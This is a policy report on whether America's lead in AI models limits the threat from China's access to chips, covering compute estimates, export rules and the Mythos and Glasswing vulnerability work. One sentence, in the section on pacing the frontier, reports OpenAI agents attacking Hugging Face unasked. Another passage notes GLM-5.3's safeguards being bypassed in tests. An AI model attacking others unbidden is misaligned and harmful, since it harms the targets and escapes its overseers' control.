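# Does a technological lead limit the threat from a rival that can still get large amounts of hardware?

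## The question and where the United States and China stand

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, hoping to keep its own AI ahead. The best American models are better than the best Chinese ones, but China has access to a large and growing amount of hardware. Chinese companies buy the chips that the rules permit, smuggle chips that the rules forbid, rent others in foreign data centres and make some themselves. People who study the competition disagree about how much the American lead in models limits the threat from China, given its access to hardware.

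In this report, *compute* is the processing power of AI chips, and *compute volume* is the total amount a state or company can use, regardless of how good its best model is. The *frontier* is the highest level of AI capability anyone has reached by a given date. The rival's *lag*, which is also the leader's *lead*, is the number of months between the leader reaching a level of capability and the rival reaching it.

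How dangerous is a rival that is half a year behind but can still get a million chips? This is close to a real case. ByteDance and Alibaba, two of China's largest technology companies, applied to the US government for 1.12 million of Nvidia's H200 chips, which are powerful but not the newest. The companies wanted to put them in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. The Commerce Department returned the applications without acting on them. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, approval would have added about as much compute as Chinese companies now rent abroad in total.

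Some argue that staying ahead is what counts, because the leader can prepare for anything the rival will be able to do. Others argue that a large number of chips is dangerous even when the rival's model is some months old. A third view is that the distinction between having a better model and having many chips will not last, because enough chips eventually produce a frontier model.

Nvidia and Anthropic, two of the most vocal companies in the debate, both have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied President Trump in 2025 to let sales to China resume, warning of a $5.5 billion loss (Blablová and Rahman, *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, 2025). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, competes with Chinese labs for customers and argued in *2028* (2026) that the United States should keep them behind.

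### What chips are for

AI developers use compute for experiments, training and inference. In experiments, researchers test new methods on a small scale to learn which are worth a full training run. Training then produces the model by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, until it performs well. Inference is running the finished model. Each running copy, or instance, works on its own task and occupies chips while it does so. Testimony that Hudson Institute published in June 2026 gives these three uses as the reason frontier AI rewards scale.

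Frontier capability comes from training and experiments, and a single training run uses little of a country's hardware. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the Chinese lab Moonshot used about 4.2 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train its Kimi K2 Thinking model of November 2025. An Nvidia H100 chip performs just under 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. If the chips run at 40 per cent of that speed, a reasonable assumption for a large cluster, 2,000 of them can finish the run in about two months.

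Compare that with the national supply. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from April 2026, arrives at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses different chips as the number of H100s with the same processing power. The final run of one of China's best models of late 2025 would have needed less than a thousandth of it. (The experiments behind the model are not in this sum, and training runs have grown since.)

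A developer can also use a great deal of compute on a model that others soon beat. xAI, an American lab, released Grok 3 in February 2025, and Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking nine months later. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 took more than 80 times as much compute to train. Methods had improved by the time Kimi K2 Thinking came out, and it scored higher on Epoch's index of capabilities, 145 against 139.

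Heim, in *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, compares this to manufacturing. A company with few production lines can still build one flagship product, but it cannot build many of them cheaply. Moonshot was in this position in July 2026. Its new Kimi K3 could compete with some of the leading American models, but the company reportedly had to stop taking new subscribers because it lacked the chips to serve them, according to Banyan Hill's investor newsletter *The Nvidia Scandal Could Help America Win the AI Race*.

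### What a threat depends on

The threat from a rival depends on how capable its best model is, how many copies it can run, and how long defenders have already faced models at that level. A rival that can run only a few copies of a good model poses a different problem for defenders than one that can run a million copies of a mediocre model.

Many tasks have a capability threshold, and a model below it cannot do them no matter how many copies are run. Computer hacking is a recent example. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and describes it as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish without human help. If that is right, a state with ten million chips and the previous month's best public model could not have automated this work.

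Above the threshold, the number of copies a rival can run determines how many targets it can work on at once and for how long. That number is roughly the compute available for inference divided by the compute each copy uses. More chips allow more copies, but a wasteful model gets less work out of them. Du Zheng of Georgia Tech and coauthors found that a DeepSeek model used 23 times as many tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, as an OpenAI model to reach nearly the same result on the same tasks. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* cites the study as a reason to doubt that Chinese models are cheap. The finding is also a reason not to estimate a rival's useful output from its chip count alone.

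A technological lead can also give defenders time. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a limited group of defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. By September, the Chinese lab Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, had released GLM-5.3, which has strong abilities of the same kind. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, bypassed its safeguards with simple techniques in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts. They work at Anthropic, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also rated GLM-5.3 highly on cyber tasks. Defenders had about five months with Mythos Preview before GLM-5.3 was released. How much that time helped depends on how many of the vulnerabilities had been fixed by then, which cannot be determined from the number found.

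A technological lead limits how capable the rival's best model is and gives defenders time, but it doesn't limit how many copies can run. That number depends on the chip supply. When a lab publishes its weights, as Zhipu does, anyone with suitable chips can run more copies, so the rival state's own hardware no longer limits the total.

"More hardware" is also ambiguous. It can mean more than the rival had before, or more than the leader has. The first meaning fits today's case. The 1.12 million H200s in the ByteDance and Alibaba applications would have increased ChinaTalk's April estimate of China's compute by about 40 per cent and still left China far behind the United States. A rival that is behind in models but has more compute than the leader is hypothetical. None of the estimates below puts China in that position, now or in 2030, but the case is worth considering because some arguments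 about volume only work there.

### How far behind the best Chinese models are

The longest series comes from Epoch AI, whose Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmark tests into one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. If an American model first reaches a given score in January and a Chinese model reaches it in July, the lag is six months. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The comparison covers models only up to December 2025.

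Epoch AI also compares closed models with open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download. Because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, this comparison is a rough substitute for a comparison of the two countries in 2026. Epoch found that open-weight models trailed by an average of four months between January and May 2026. The gap appears longer on hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry places GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier, using a version of the index that covers only cyber tasks.

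The UK's AI Security Institute had found a similar range in its own tests in July, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. On 70 separate cyber tasks, Zhipu's earlier GLM-5.2 equalled a Claude model from four months before. The gap was closer to seven months in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institute trusts the network result less because it is based on fewer scenarios. For most of 2025, the institute had put the gap at six to ten months.

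Part of the spread comes from the tests. Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found that Chinese models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can read, and eight to ten months behind on private ones. A US government study in May found a similar gap. Tveit Ihle suspects that Chinese labs train their models to do well on the public tests, perhaps without meaning to. GLM-5.2 partly fits this pattern. Hindustan Times reports that it was seven months behind on one private benchmark and a year behind on another. But it beat a two-month-old OpenAI model on a new set of office tasks that it could not have trained for.

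In October 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis moved its index to harder questions that developers had not seen. According to Banyan Hill, Anthropic's leading Claude model scored 58, Moonshot's newer Kimi model 46, and the best open-weight model 32. A 12-point gap does not correspond to a fixed number of months, but its direction is consistent with Tveit Ihle's finding that unfamiliar questions favour the American models.

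Other measures make the lead look small. The Next Web (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index put the best American model less than three per cent ahead of the best Chinese one. The underlying figures, which Heffernan (2026) gives in *United States vs China*, are ratings of 1,503 and 1,464 on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. Under the standard formula for such ratings, a difference of 39 points means that voters prefer the American model about 56 times in 100. These votes are informative about ordinary use but give very little evidence of whether a model can break into a network, because two models that most users can hardly tell apart may still differ in whether they can complete a task near the limit of their abilities.

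A reasonable central estimate of the gap between US and Chinese models in autumn 2026 is six or seven months, with a larger gap on unfamiliar tasks. This estimate covers only models that outsiders can test, and the leading labs also have stronger models that they keep private.

### How much compute each side has

The American lead in compute is much larger, although its size depends heavily on what one counts. The broadest comparison is in Rhodium Group's note *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2, 2026). It compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute Chinese firms can use, including what they rent abroad, and projects the ratio under two policies.

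In one scenario, Washington lets Chinese firms rent American compute through large American cloud companies. The ratio then peaks at 7 to 1 in 2027 and falls by 2030 to 5 to 1, or to 3 to 1 if China also expands its own chip production. In the other, Washington enforces controls on renting and smuggling and withdraws permission to sell H200s. This doubles the 2027 ratio to 12 to 1. By 2030 the ratio rises to 17 to 1 if Chinese production grows slowly, or drops to 5 to 1 if it grows fast. The 2030 range is wide because, once the foreign channels close, most of the uncertainty is about how fast Chinese chip production will grow.

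The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, starts from a ratio of about 16 to 1 in training compute. Heffernan reports that, in its analysis, an advantage that large would imply a lead of about 13 months, but distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's outputs, reduces the actual lead to about six and a half months.

Epoch AI has used customs records and production data to estimate where the world's new AI hardware has gone. About 72 per cent of the processing power added between 2022 and June 2026 went to the United States and under 10 per cent to China, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*. The American share reached 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. China received 18 per cent of the chips, nearly twice its share of the processing power, because its chips are weaker on average.

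The gap between the two countries is widest in manufacturing. The Institute for Progress expects Huawei, China's main chip designer, to produce chips in 2026 with the combined computing power of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's recent B300s, against 6.89 million for the United States. Hudson Institute summarises this as one to two per cent of US production.

These figures are consistent because they count different things. Rhodium's comparison counts a chip that ByteDance rents in Malaysia towards China's total, while a tally of where hardware went would count it towards Malaysia's. The Huawei figure covers one company's output in one year and leaves out everything China imports, smuggles or rents. Rhodium's measure is the most useful for judging a threat, since a copy of a model works equally well wherever its chips are and whoever made them.

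### Where China's chips come from

ChinaTalk's April count is the most detailed public breakdown by source. ChinaTalk added up company reports and sales estimates where they exist. For smuggled and rented chips, it ran a simulation many thousands of times, each time drawing every unknown quantity at random from a plausible range, and reported the middle of the results.

| Source | Estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range | Share |
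|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | 36% |
| Domestic | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | 32% |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | 16% |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | 100% |

A second ChinaTalk analyst instead estimated how much compute China's models would need for training and for serving users, and also arrived at roughly 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk considers the figure reliable only to within an order of magnitude.

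Measuring in H100-equivalents also distorts the table, because the unit reflects arithmetic speed and ignores memory, which matters a great deal in inference. Between late 2023 and April 2025, China bought about 1.5 million H20s, a chip that Nvidia designed to stay under the export limits. The table counts them as 224,000 H100-equivalents, yet ChinaTalk considers an H20 arguably better than an H100 at running models. The table therefore probably understates how many copies of a model China can run.

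**Domestic chips.** Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the 904,000, and the rest comes from Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and smaller firms. The term "domestic" overstates how much China makes itself. Heim estimates that Huawei used a proxy company to obtain about three million chip dies, the silicon pieces at the core of a processor, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in breach of export rules. China's own production is limited by a shortage of advanced memory, and its factories waste much of their output. Even so, the bank UBS expects domestic firms to supply nearly 90 per cent of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 per cent in 2025, according to Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

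The number for **legal imports** is the most reliable of the four, because the sellers are public companies. These imports could have risen steeply in 2026. TIME reported that rules the Trump administration announced in January might have given Chinese companies access to 890,000 H200s, more than twice the number of chips that Chinese manufacturers would make that year. But China in effect blocked the imports to help its own chipmakers, and Nvidia said in November that it was no longer shipping H200s, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*. Mint reports that many of the chips are in Hong Kong, and that Beijing could let them into the mainland.

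**Smuggled chips.** Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This is higher than ChinaTalk's figure. Epoch used two methods. It collected indictments and press reports about chips that left the legal supply chain, nearly 300,000 in total, and scaled that number up, assuming that investigators notice about a quarter of the traffic. It also estimated how many dealers sell banned chips inside China and how much each one sells.

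Epoch and ChinaTalk differ more over the type of chips smuggled in 2025 than over the number, since Epoch assumes that more of them were from Nvidia's powerful Blackwell generation. The detection rate matters more than either difference. The estimated total is eight times as high if investigators notice one chip in ten as it is if they notice eight in ten.

Epoch estimates that smuggled chips provide about a third of China's compute, whereas they make up a sixth of the total in ChinaTalk's table. Most of the difference arises because Epoch leaves rented chips out of China's total. Without rented chips, the smuggled share in ChinaTalk's table rises to a quarter.

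**Rented chips.** Chips rented in data centres abroad, known as *remote access*, are the hardest source of compute to measure because cloud companies do not disclose their customers. ChinaTalk's table puts them at more than a third of China's compute. By November, a new version of ChinaTalk's model put the share at only about a fifth, while the Institute for Progress puts it at nearly a quarter, according to Mint. The lower share does not mean that Chinese firms rent less. ChinaTalk now estimates the rented pool at about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, which would imply a total Chinese supply of roughly six million.

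The rented chips are also better suited to training a leading model than the average Chinese chip. They are in large clusters, which such training requires, and many are from the Blackwell generation, which Chinese companies cannot legally import. ChinaTalk counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips when it estimates the compute usable for frontier training. By that count, renting supplies a third of this compute.

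### The remote access rule of November 2026

Until this autumn, Chinese companies could generally rent advanced chips legally. On November 16, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, issued a rule to restrict this, which took effect three days later. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese-owned companies more compute than about 760 H100s provide. That limit is low enough to cover large inference deployments as well as training. The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for buyers based in the United States, and it tightens the checks on foreign factories that make chips for Chinese designers.

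The bureau will decide on applications case by case. Some operators that already serve Chinese customers have until February 17, 2027 to obtain permission, according to Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. As written, the rule does not cover data centres inside the United States. It also exempts compute that serves only commercial recommender systems, the software that picks the next video or product for a user. This exemption could cover a lot of compute, since the company that runs the two largest sites in the Malaysian state of Johor earns 69 per cent of its revenue from a single short-video company, probably ByteDance.

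ChinaTalk estimates that, by the end of 2028, the growth of China's frontier-usable compute will be delayed by a little over a month for every 10% of its rented compute that the rule actually stops. Stopping half of it would delay that growth by five or six months. The delay in capability could well be shorter than the delay in compute.

The first effects on models may come sooner. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but a source told Reuters that the restrictions could delay it to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot's major releases, now about six months apart, could come more than a year apart if it loses all its overseas compute. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible lag at up to nine months. The restrictions will affect some companies more than others. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to hold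 large stockpiles of Nvidia chips, while DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu make no profit and depend on new releases to raise money.

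## The case that staying ahead limits the danger

Two arguments support the view that a technological lead limits the danger from a rival. Jensen Huang of Nvidia argues that the United States should be first and have the most compute, and that it can still sell chips to China. The other argument is that the leader reaches each dangerous capability before the rival does and can use the time in between to prepare. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, relies on a form of the second argument but wants to stop the sales that Huang defends.

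### Huang's case for selling chips

In *Jensen Huang*, a podcast interview from April 2026, Dwarkesh Patel presented Huang with the main objection. Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview a few days earlier, and Patel asked whether it would threaten American security if Chinese labs had enough chips to train a similar model and run millions of copies of it.

Huang replied that China already has enough compute for the feared uses of AI. He said that Anthropic had trained Mythos on a "fairly mundane" amount of ordinary hardware, and that China has plenty of hardware like it. By his account, China also makes about 60 per cent of the world's mainstream chips, has half of its AI researchers, and has so much energy that it can combine older chips where it lacks newer ones. If he is right, refusing to sell China more chips would not prevent those uses. He would rather have American and Chinese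 researchers talk and agree on what people should not use AI for.

He told Patel that the United States should always be first and always have more, and Nvidia gives American labs the first chance to buy its newest chips. But he opposes giving up the Chinese market. Half of all AI developers are in China, he says, and as long as they write software for Nvidia's chips, the models they publish will run best on American hardware wherever people use them. If they move to Huawei's chips, he expects American hardware to be at a disadvantage in places such as India, the Middle East and Africa.

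This case combines a claim about the American lead with a claim about a threshold, by which Huang means an amount of compute rather than a level of model capability. For something AI can already do, such as finding flaws in software, the argument rests mainly on the threshold claim. The lead adds little, since by Huang's account China can do it too. Nobody knows how much compute will be needed for capabilities that no model has yet, so for those the argument depends on the United States reaching them first.

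The two claims are compatible only if the sales don't shrink the lead. Huang says that Nvidia can beat Huawei in China because its chips are better, but also that China would do the same things without them. Patel asked him how both could be true, and Huang answered that people take the only choice they have when there is no better one. A lab can indeed prefer Nvidia and still manage with Huawei, but it matters how well it manages. If it does nearly as well with Huawei, Nvidia's sales add little danger, but the lab also has little reason to stay with Nvidia. If it does much worse, the sales keep developers on American technology but also add a good deal to what China can do. A strong commercial case for selling therefore makes it harder to believe that the sales change little.

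Huang tried to avoid this by saying that his chips are better because they are easier to program, not because they provide more compute. This doesn't help his argument much, because tools that save developers time speed up their research too.

Huang credits most of the progress in AI to better algorithms, and he says that China has half of the researchers who invent them. If he is right, it is unclear why having the most chips should keep the United States ahead. Patel argues that compute makes researchers productive, and he notes that the heads of Chinese labs name compute as their bottleneck. On that view, the US lead does depend on chips, and selling some of them to China reduces it.

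Events since April support Huang on one point. With GLM-5.3, a Chinese lab built a model with strong hacking abilities from the chips it could get. But that doesn't show how many copies China can run, and Patel had also argued that a million AI hackers are more dangerous than a thousand. China's own chip supply is also smaller than Huang suggested when he said that Huawei had shipped "millions" of chips. An analysis that Anthropic cites puts Huawei's total computing power at four per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and two per cent in 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. Four per cent of Nvidia's output is more than enough to train a good model, but it is small enough that American sales could add a great deal to it.

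The benefit Huang expects from the sales is also uncertain. Patel noted that Tesla and Apple sold excellent products in China for years without stopping Chinese competitors from catching up. Huang thinks computing platforms are much harder to leave than car brands, and the long survival of Intel's x86 design is some evidence for this. But Beijing effectively blocked imports of the H200 to help its own chipmakers, so Washington cannot keep Chinese developers on American chips just by permitting the sales.

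The most defensible version of Huang's position is that the United States should sell older chips, keep the newest ones, and accept a slightly smaller lead in return for the commercial benefits. Huang and Patel never discuss the quantities that determine whether the loss would be small. Huang also never explains what the United States should do with its lead. Patel said that an early lead would give Americans time to prepare for attacks, which is the best reason to think that being first makes anyone safer, but Huang turned to the harm that export controls do to the chip industry.

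### Why the biggest spender gets there first

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the clearest account of why the leader should have time to prepare. They model how money becomes AI performance in two steps. A developer spends *i* dollars on training. The price of hardware determines how many operations those dollars buy, and the quality of the algorithms determines how good a model those operations produce. In symbols, performance is

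*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)),

where *f*ₕ converts dollars into operations and *f*ₐ converts operations into performance. Hardware gets cheaper and algorithms get better, so both functions improve with time.

Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of falling training costs. The *access effect* is that more actors can afford to reach any given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The *performance effect* is that any given budget buys a better model than before. This is true of large budgets too, so the biggest spender moves on to new capabilities while others are reaching the old ones.

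Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with three actors but give no figures, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose a large developer spends $1 billion on each training run, a medium one $125 million and a small one $1 million. A dangerous capability, X, initially costs $2 billion to reach, and the cost halves every six months. That rate is realistic. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that algorithmic progress in image recognition halved the compute needed every nine months, and that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years. Together these would halve the cost about every six and a half months.

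| Month | Cost of reaching X | Who can afford X | What $1 billion buys, at starting prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2 billion | Nobody | $1 billion |
| 6 | $1 billion | Large | $2 billion |
| 24 | $125 million | Large and medium | $16 billion |
| 66 | about $1 million | All three | about $2 trillion |

The large developer reaches X after six months and the medium one after 24, so defenders have 18 months in between. When the medium developer reaches X, the large one can already train a model that takes eight times as much effective compute as X, and can use that better model for defence.

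The large developer spends eight times as much as the medium one, so the cost of X has to halve three more times before the medium developer can afford it. At one halving every six months, that takes 18 months. In general, the lag equals the time it takes costs to halve, multiplied by the number of doublings between the two budgets. Faster progress therefore shortens the lag, which is bad for defenders. If costs halve every three months, the same eightfold advantage gives them only nine months.

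The rule also allows a rough check of Huang's claim that further sales change little. The Institute for Progress estimates that a 16-fold advantage in compute gives a lead of about 13 months, a figure that ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* also uses. Sixteen-fold is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. The H200s that ByteDance and Alibaba applied for would have increased China's compute by about 40 per cent, or half a doubling. If the leading Chinese labs had received their share, the sale would have shortened the lead by about a month and a half. The actual loss might be smaller, because distillation already cancels about half of the 13 months. A single sale of this size would therefore shorten the lead slightly, but several together would shorten it a good deal more, since each doubling of China's compute removes over three months.

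Pilz and colleagues relax three of the model's simplifying assumptions. The first is that budgets stay constant, but the biggest developers have increased their spending fastest, which lengthens their lead. The second is that everyone benefits equally from better algorithms, but developers keep many of their discoveries secret, which also lengthens the lead. The third is that actors can use only models they train themselves. If a developer publishes its weights or a spy steals them, the lead ends at once, regardless of what anyone spent.

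Pilz and colleagues use the term "critical period" for the time between the first discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious actors. They caution that the leader can use this time to prepare a defence only if it notices the capability, which testing may miss, and if a defence is possible. A model that is very good at predicting proteins may not find a cure for a toxin that somebody designed with a weaker model. Even where a defence exists, it may need access to sensitive networks and legal permission to act without a human in charge.

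The gap is widest against individuals and narrowest against well-funded states like China, which can train models close to the frontier. It also closes when a task has a *performance ceiling*, a point beyond which a better model is no more useful. Once the leader reaches the ceiling, it cannot get further ahead, and the rival catches up. Pilz and colleagues think the leader may still defend itself by running more copies of its model, in which case how much compute it has matters more than how good the model is.

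Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, centres a policy argument on a similar interval in her essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She calls the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an *adaptation buffer*. Toner doubts that governments can stop capabilities from spreading as costs fall, at least without very intrusive controls. She would rather they use each buffer to make society harder to hurt.

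A rival state normally acquires a new AI capability before the general public does, so the leader's buffer against the public is longer than its lead over the state. Zhipu removes this difference by publishing its models' weights. Once GLM-5.3 was available for download, criminals with suitable hardware could use it as soon as the Chinese government could.

### What defenders did with their head start in 2026

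The months after April 2026 tested this argument. Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. Instead, it started Project Glasswing, which gave the model to organisations such as Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation so they could secure critical software before other AI systems could attack it, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) describes. GLM-5.3 came out about five months later.

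The best result came from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Its engineers found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing the model, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*. That is more than ten times as many as they found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Mozilla controls its own code, employs people to repair it and can send updates to users. The internet company Cloudflare identified 2,000 flaws and rated 400 of them high or critical in severity.

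Repairs to open-source software went much more slowly. Volunteers maintain many of these programs, and companies everywhere build on them. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and by late May it had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, of which they had patched 75. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly, according to Techzine.

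The gap between flaws found and flaws fixed grew over the summer and autumn. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) follows Anthropic's public ledger of flaws in open-source software. On September 8, around the time GLM-5.3 ended the head start, Anthropic had 26,153 findings and had marked 202 as fixed. By November 2, it had 37,966 findings and 217 fixes.

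These figures make the record look worse than it was. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared VulnCheck's analysis with Anthropic's dashboard and found that maintainers had released fixes for 629 of the flaws. VulnCheck's lower figure of 217 counts only flaws marked as fixed in the ledger. The total of 37,966 is also a poor basis for comparison, because maintainers can't fix flaws they haven't been told about. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to them, so they had fixed about one in eight. Many of the reports were also recent. The ledger grew from 2,736 to 7,349 entries between September and November.

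The public count also excludes what Glasswing's partners repaired in their own products. They found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Nobody has published how many of these the partners fixed. If most partners work as Mozilla does, the public count omits the great majority of repairs.

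Anthropic, which sells the model, and VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, both have a commercial interest in this dispute, but they agree that the delay arises in checking possible flaws. Anthropic says in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that its staff had been able to check only about 6,000 of more than 29,000. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), the company then sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to projects that had asked for everything, which left the checking to their maintainers. The maintainer of curl, a program that transfers data in a vast number of devices, rejected 19 of 34 such reports because they did not describe vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor, and had yet to assess nine.

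VulnCheck argues that the danger itself is smaller than Anthropic claimed, because attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities that credit Anthropic. This low number is a useful check on the more alarming predictions, but it would also be low if defenders had fixed these flaws before attackers learned of them, which was the purpose of the head start. Published vulnerabilities are the most likely to have a fix. The count is weak evidence about the thousands that remain private.

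The head start therefore helped organisations that could make repairs quickly. By the summer, the slow part for much open-source software had become checking reports and writing fixes rather than finding flaws. A longer lead would have given maintainers more time, but more people to do this work would probably have achieved more each month.

### Why attackers may benefit first

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, two researchers on AI governance, studied who benefits when attackers and defenders both invest more (*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, 2019). In their simple models of ground invasions and of attacks on software flaws, growing investment favours attackers at first and defenders once it is high enough.

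When attackers and defenders both get better at finding software flaws, the number that attackers can exploit can rise before it falls. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, each side finds any given flaw with the same probability, and defenders fix everything they find. If both sides find 10 per cent of the flaws, attackers find ten, of which defenders have fixed one, so nine remain. If both find half, attackers find 50, of which defenders have fixed 25, so 25 remain. If both find 90 per cent, the number falls back to nine. AI that makes searching easier for everybody could therefore increase the danger until both sides find about half of the flaws, and reduce it after that.

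A lead lets defenders avoid the stage when both sides have found about half the flaws, which is when attackers have the most flaws they can use. If a program has 100 flaws and each side finds them independently, attackers who have found 50 per cent can use 25 of them when defenders have fixed 50 per cent, but only five when defenders have fixed 90 per cent. This is the best argument for giving a model like Mythos Preview to defenders first.

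But this depends on how many flaws defenders fix. By November, maintainers had fixed roughly one in eight of Anthropic's open-source reports. If defenders again find 90 per cent of the flaws but fix only one in eight of those, attackers who find 50 of every 100 flaws can still use about 44 of them. If defenders fix less than half of what they find, more searching by both sides always helps attackers.

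The example assumes that the two sides find flaws independently, which is probably wrong, because similar models are likely to find similar flaws. Duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two to more than 1,600 between September and November, and VulnCheck sees this as a sign that other people find and fix the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. Overlap helps defenders who make repairs quickly, because they remove the flaws that attackers would have found, but it hurts slower defenders, because attackers are more likely to know about the flaws those defenders have left open.

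Other fields may differ. Pilz and colleagues note that Garfinkel and Dafoe found large differences between military technologies, and that missiles probably favour the attacker. A lead helps most where a defence exists and people can deploy it before the rival catches up.

### How large a lead is enough?

Some people want to use the lead instead to make AI development itself safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers must improve their models more slowly, because AI has begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI and because a group of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face over the summer without being asked to. He wants companies to keep training models but take the time to make each one safe and let outside evaluators confirm it.

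According to Zilan Qian, who researches Chinese AI policy at the GovAI institute, Amodei writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead Chinese ones. If they slow down by more, Chinese projects will pull ahead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation of why that would be dangerous. He expects Chinese projects to risk the loss of control that American companies try to prevent. If those projects avoid disaster, he thinks they will be able to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-controlled drones.

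Amodei believes that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. But the American lead is about six or seven months, so by his own rule the United States can't take an extra year unless it first extends its lead or reaches an agreement with China. He wants the United States to do both. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he thinks tighter controls on chips, smuggling and remote access, together with better security at the labs, could widen the lead over the next three to five years. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) repeats that the United States should seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

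Using a lead to slow development also shortens the head start it gives defenders. If the United States is seven months ahead and uses five of those months to slow down, defenders have only two months with the next dangerous capability before a Chinese lab reaches it.

That calculation assumes that China continues at full speed, which ChinaTalk disputes. Chinese labs train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that American labs have proven, and buy specialised training data more cheaply some months later. ChinaTalk estimates that they are six or seven months behind with this help and would be 13 or 14 months behind without it. If American labs slow down, Chinese labs have less to follow and will probably slow down too. Holding back finished models for longer could reduce the American lead even less. If American labs keep each new model private for six more months, Chinese labs lose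 about six months of material to learn from, and the gap stays roughly the same.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) reaches a similar conclusion but puts more weight on the American advantage in compute, about nine to one, than on a research lead of a few months. With that much more compute, the United States could slow down for safety and still match China's research speed using only part of its hardware. Parrack cautions, however, that a lead is worth little if China can steal the weights or copy the methods overnight, and that American labs are not on course to protect themselves against a foreign state. Some of the time gained by slowing down would therefore have to go into security.

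None of this establishes how large the lead has to be. On a visit to Washington, Qian heard several people say that the United States should get further ahead of China so that it could feel comfortable slowing down. She asked them how far ahead was far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She concluded from the policies they favoured that their implicit answer was "the larger, the better". Qian thinks fear of China explains this more than any measured gap does. When China's models turn out to be behind, people point to its electricity, engineers or data instead. She expects the demand to get ahead first to be a permanent argument against slowing down unless someone addresses this fear.

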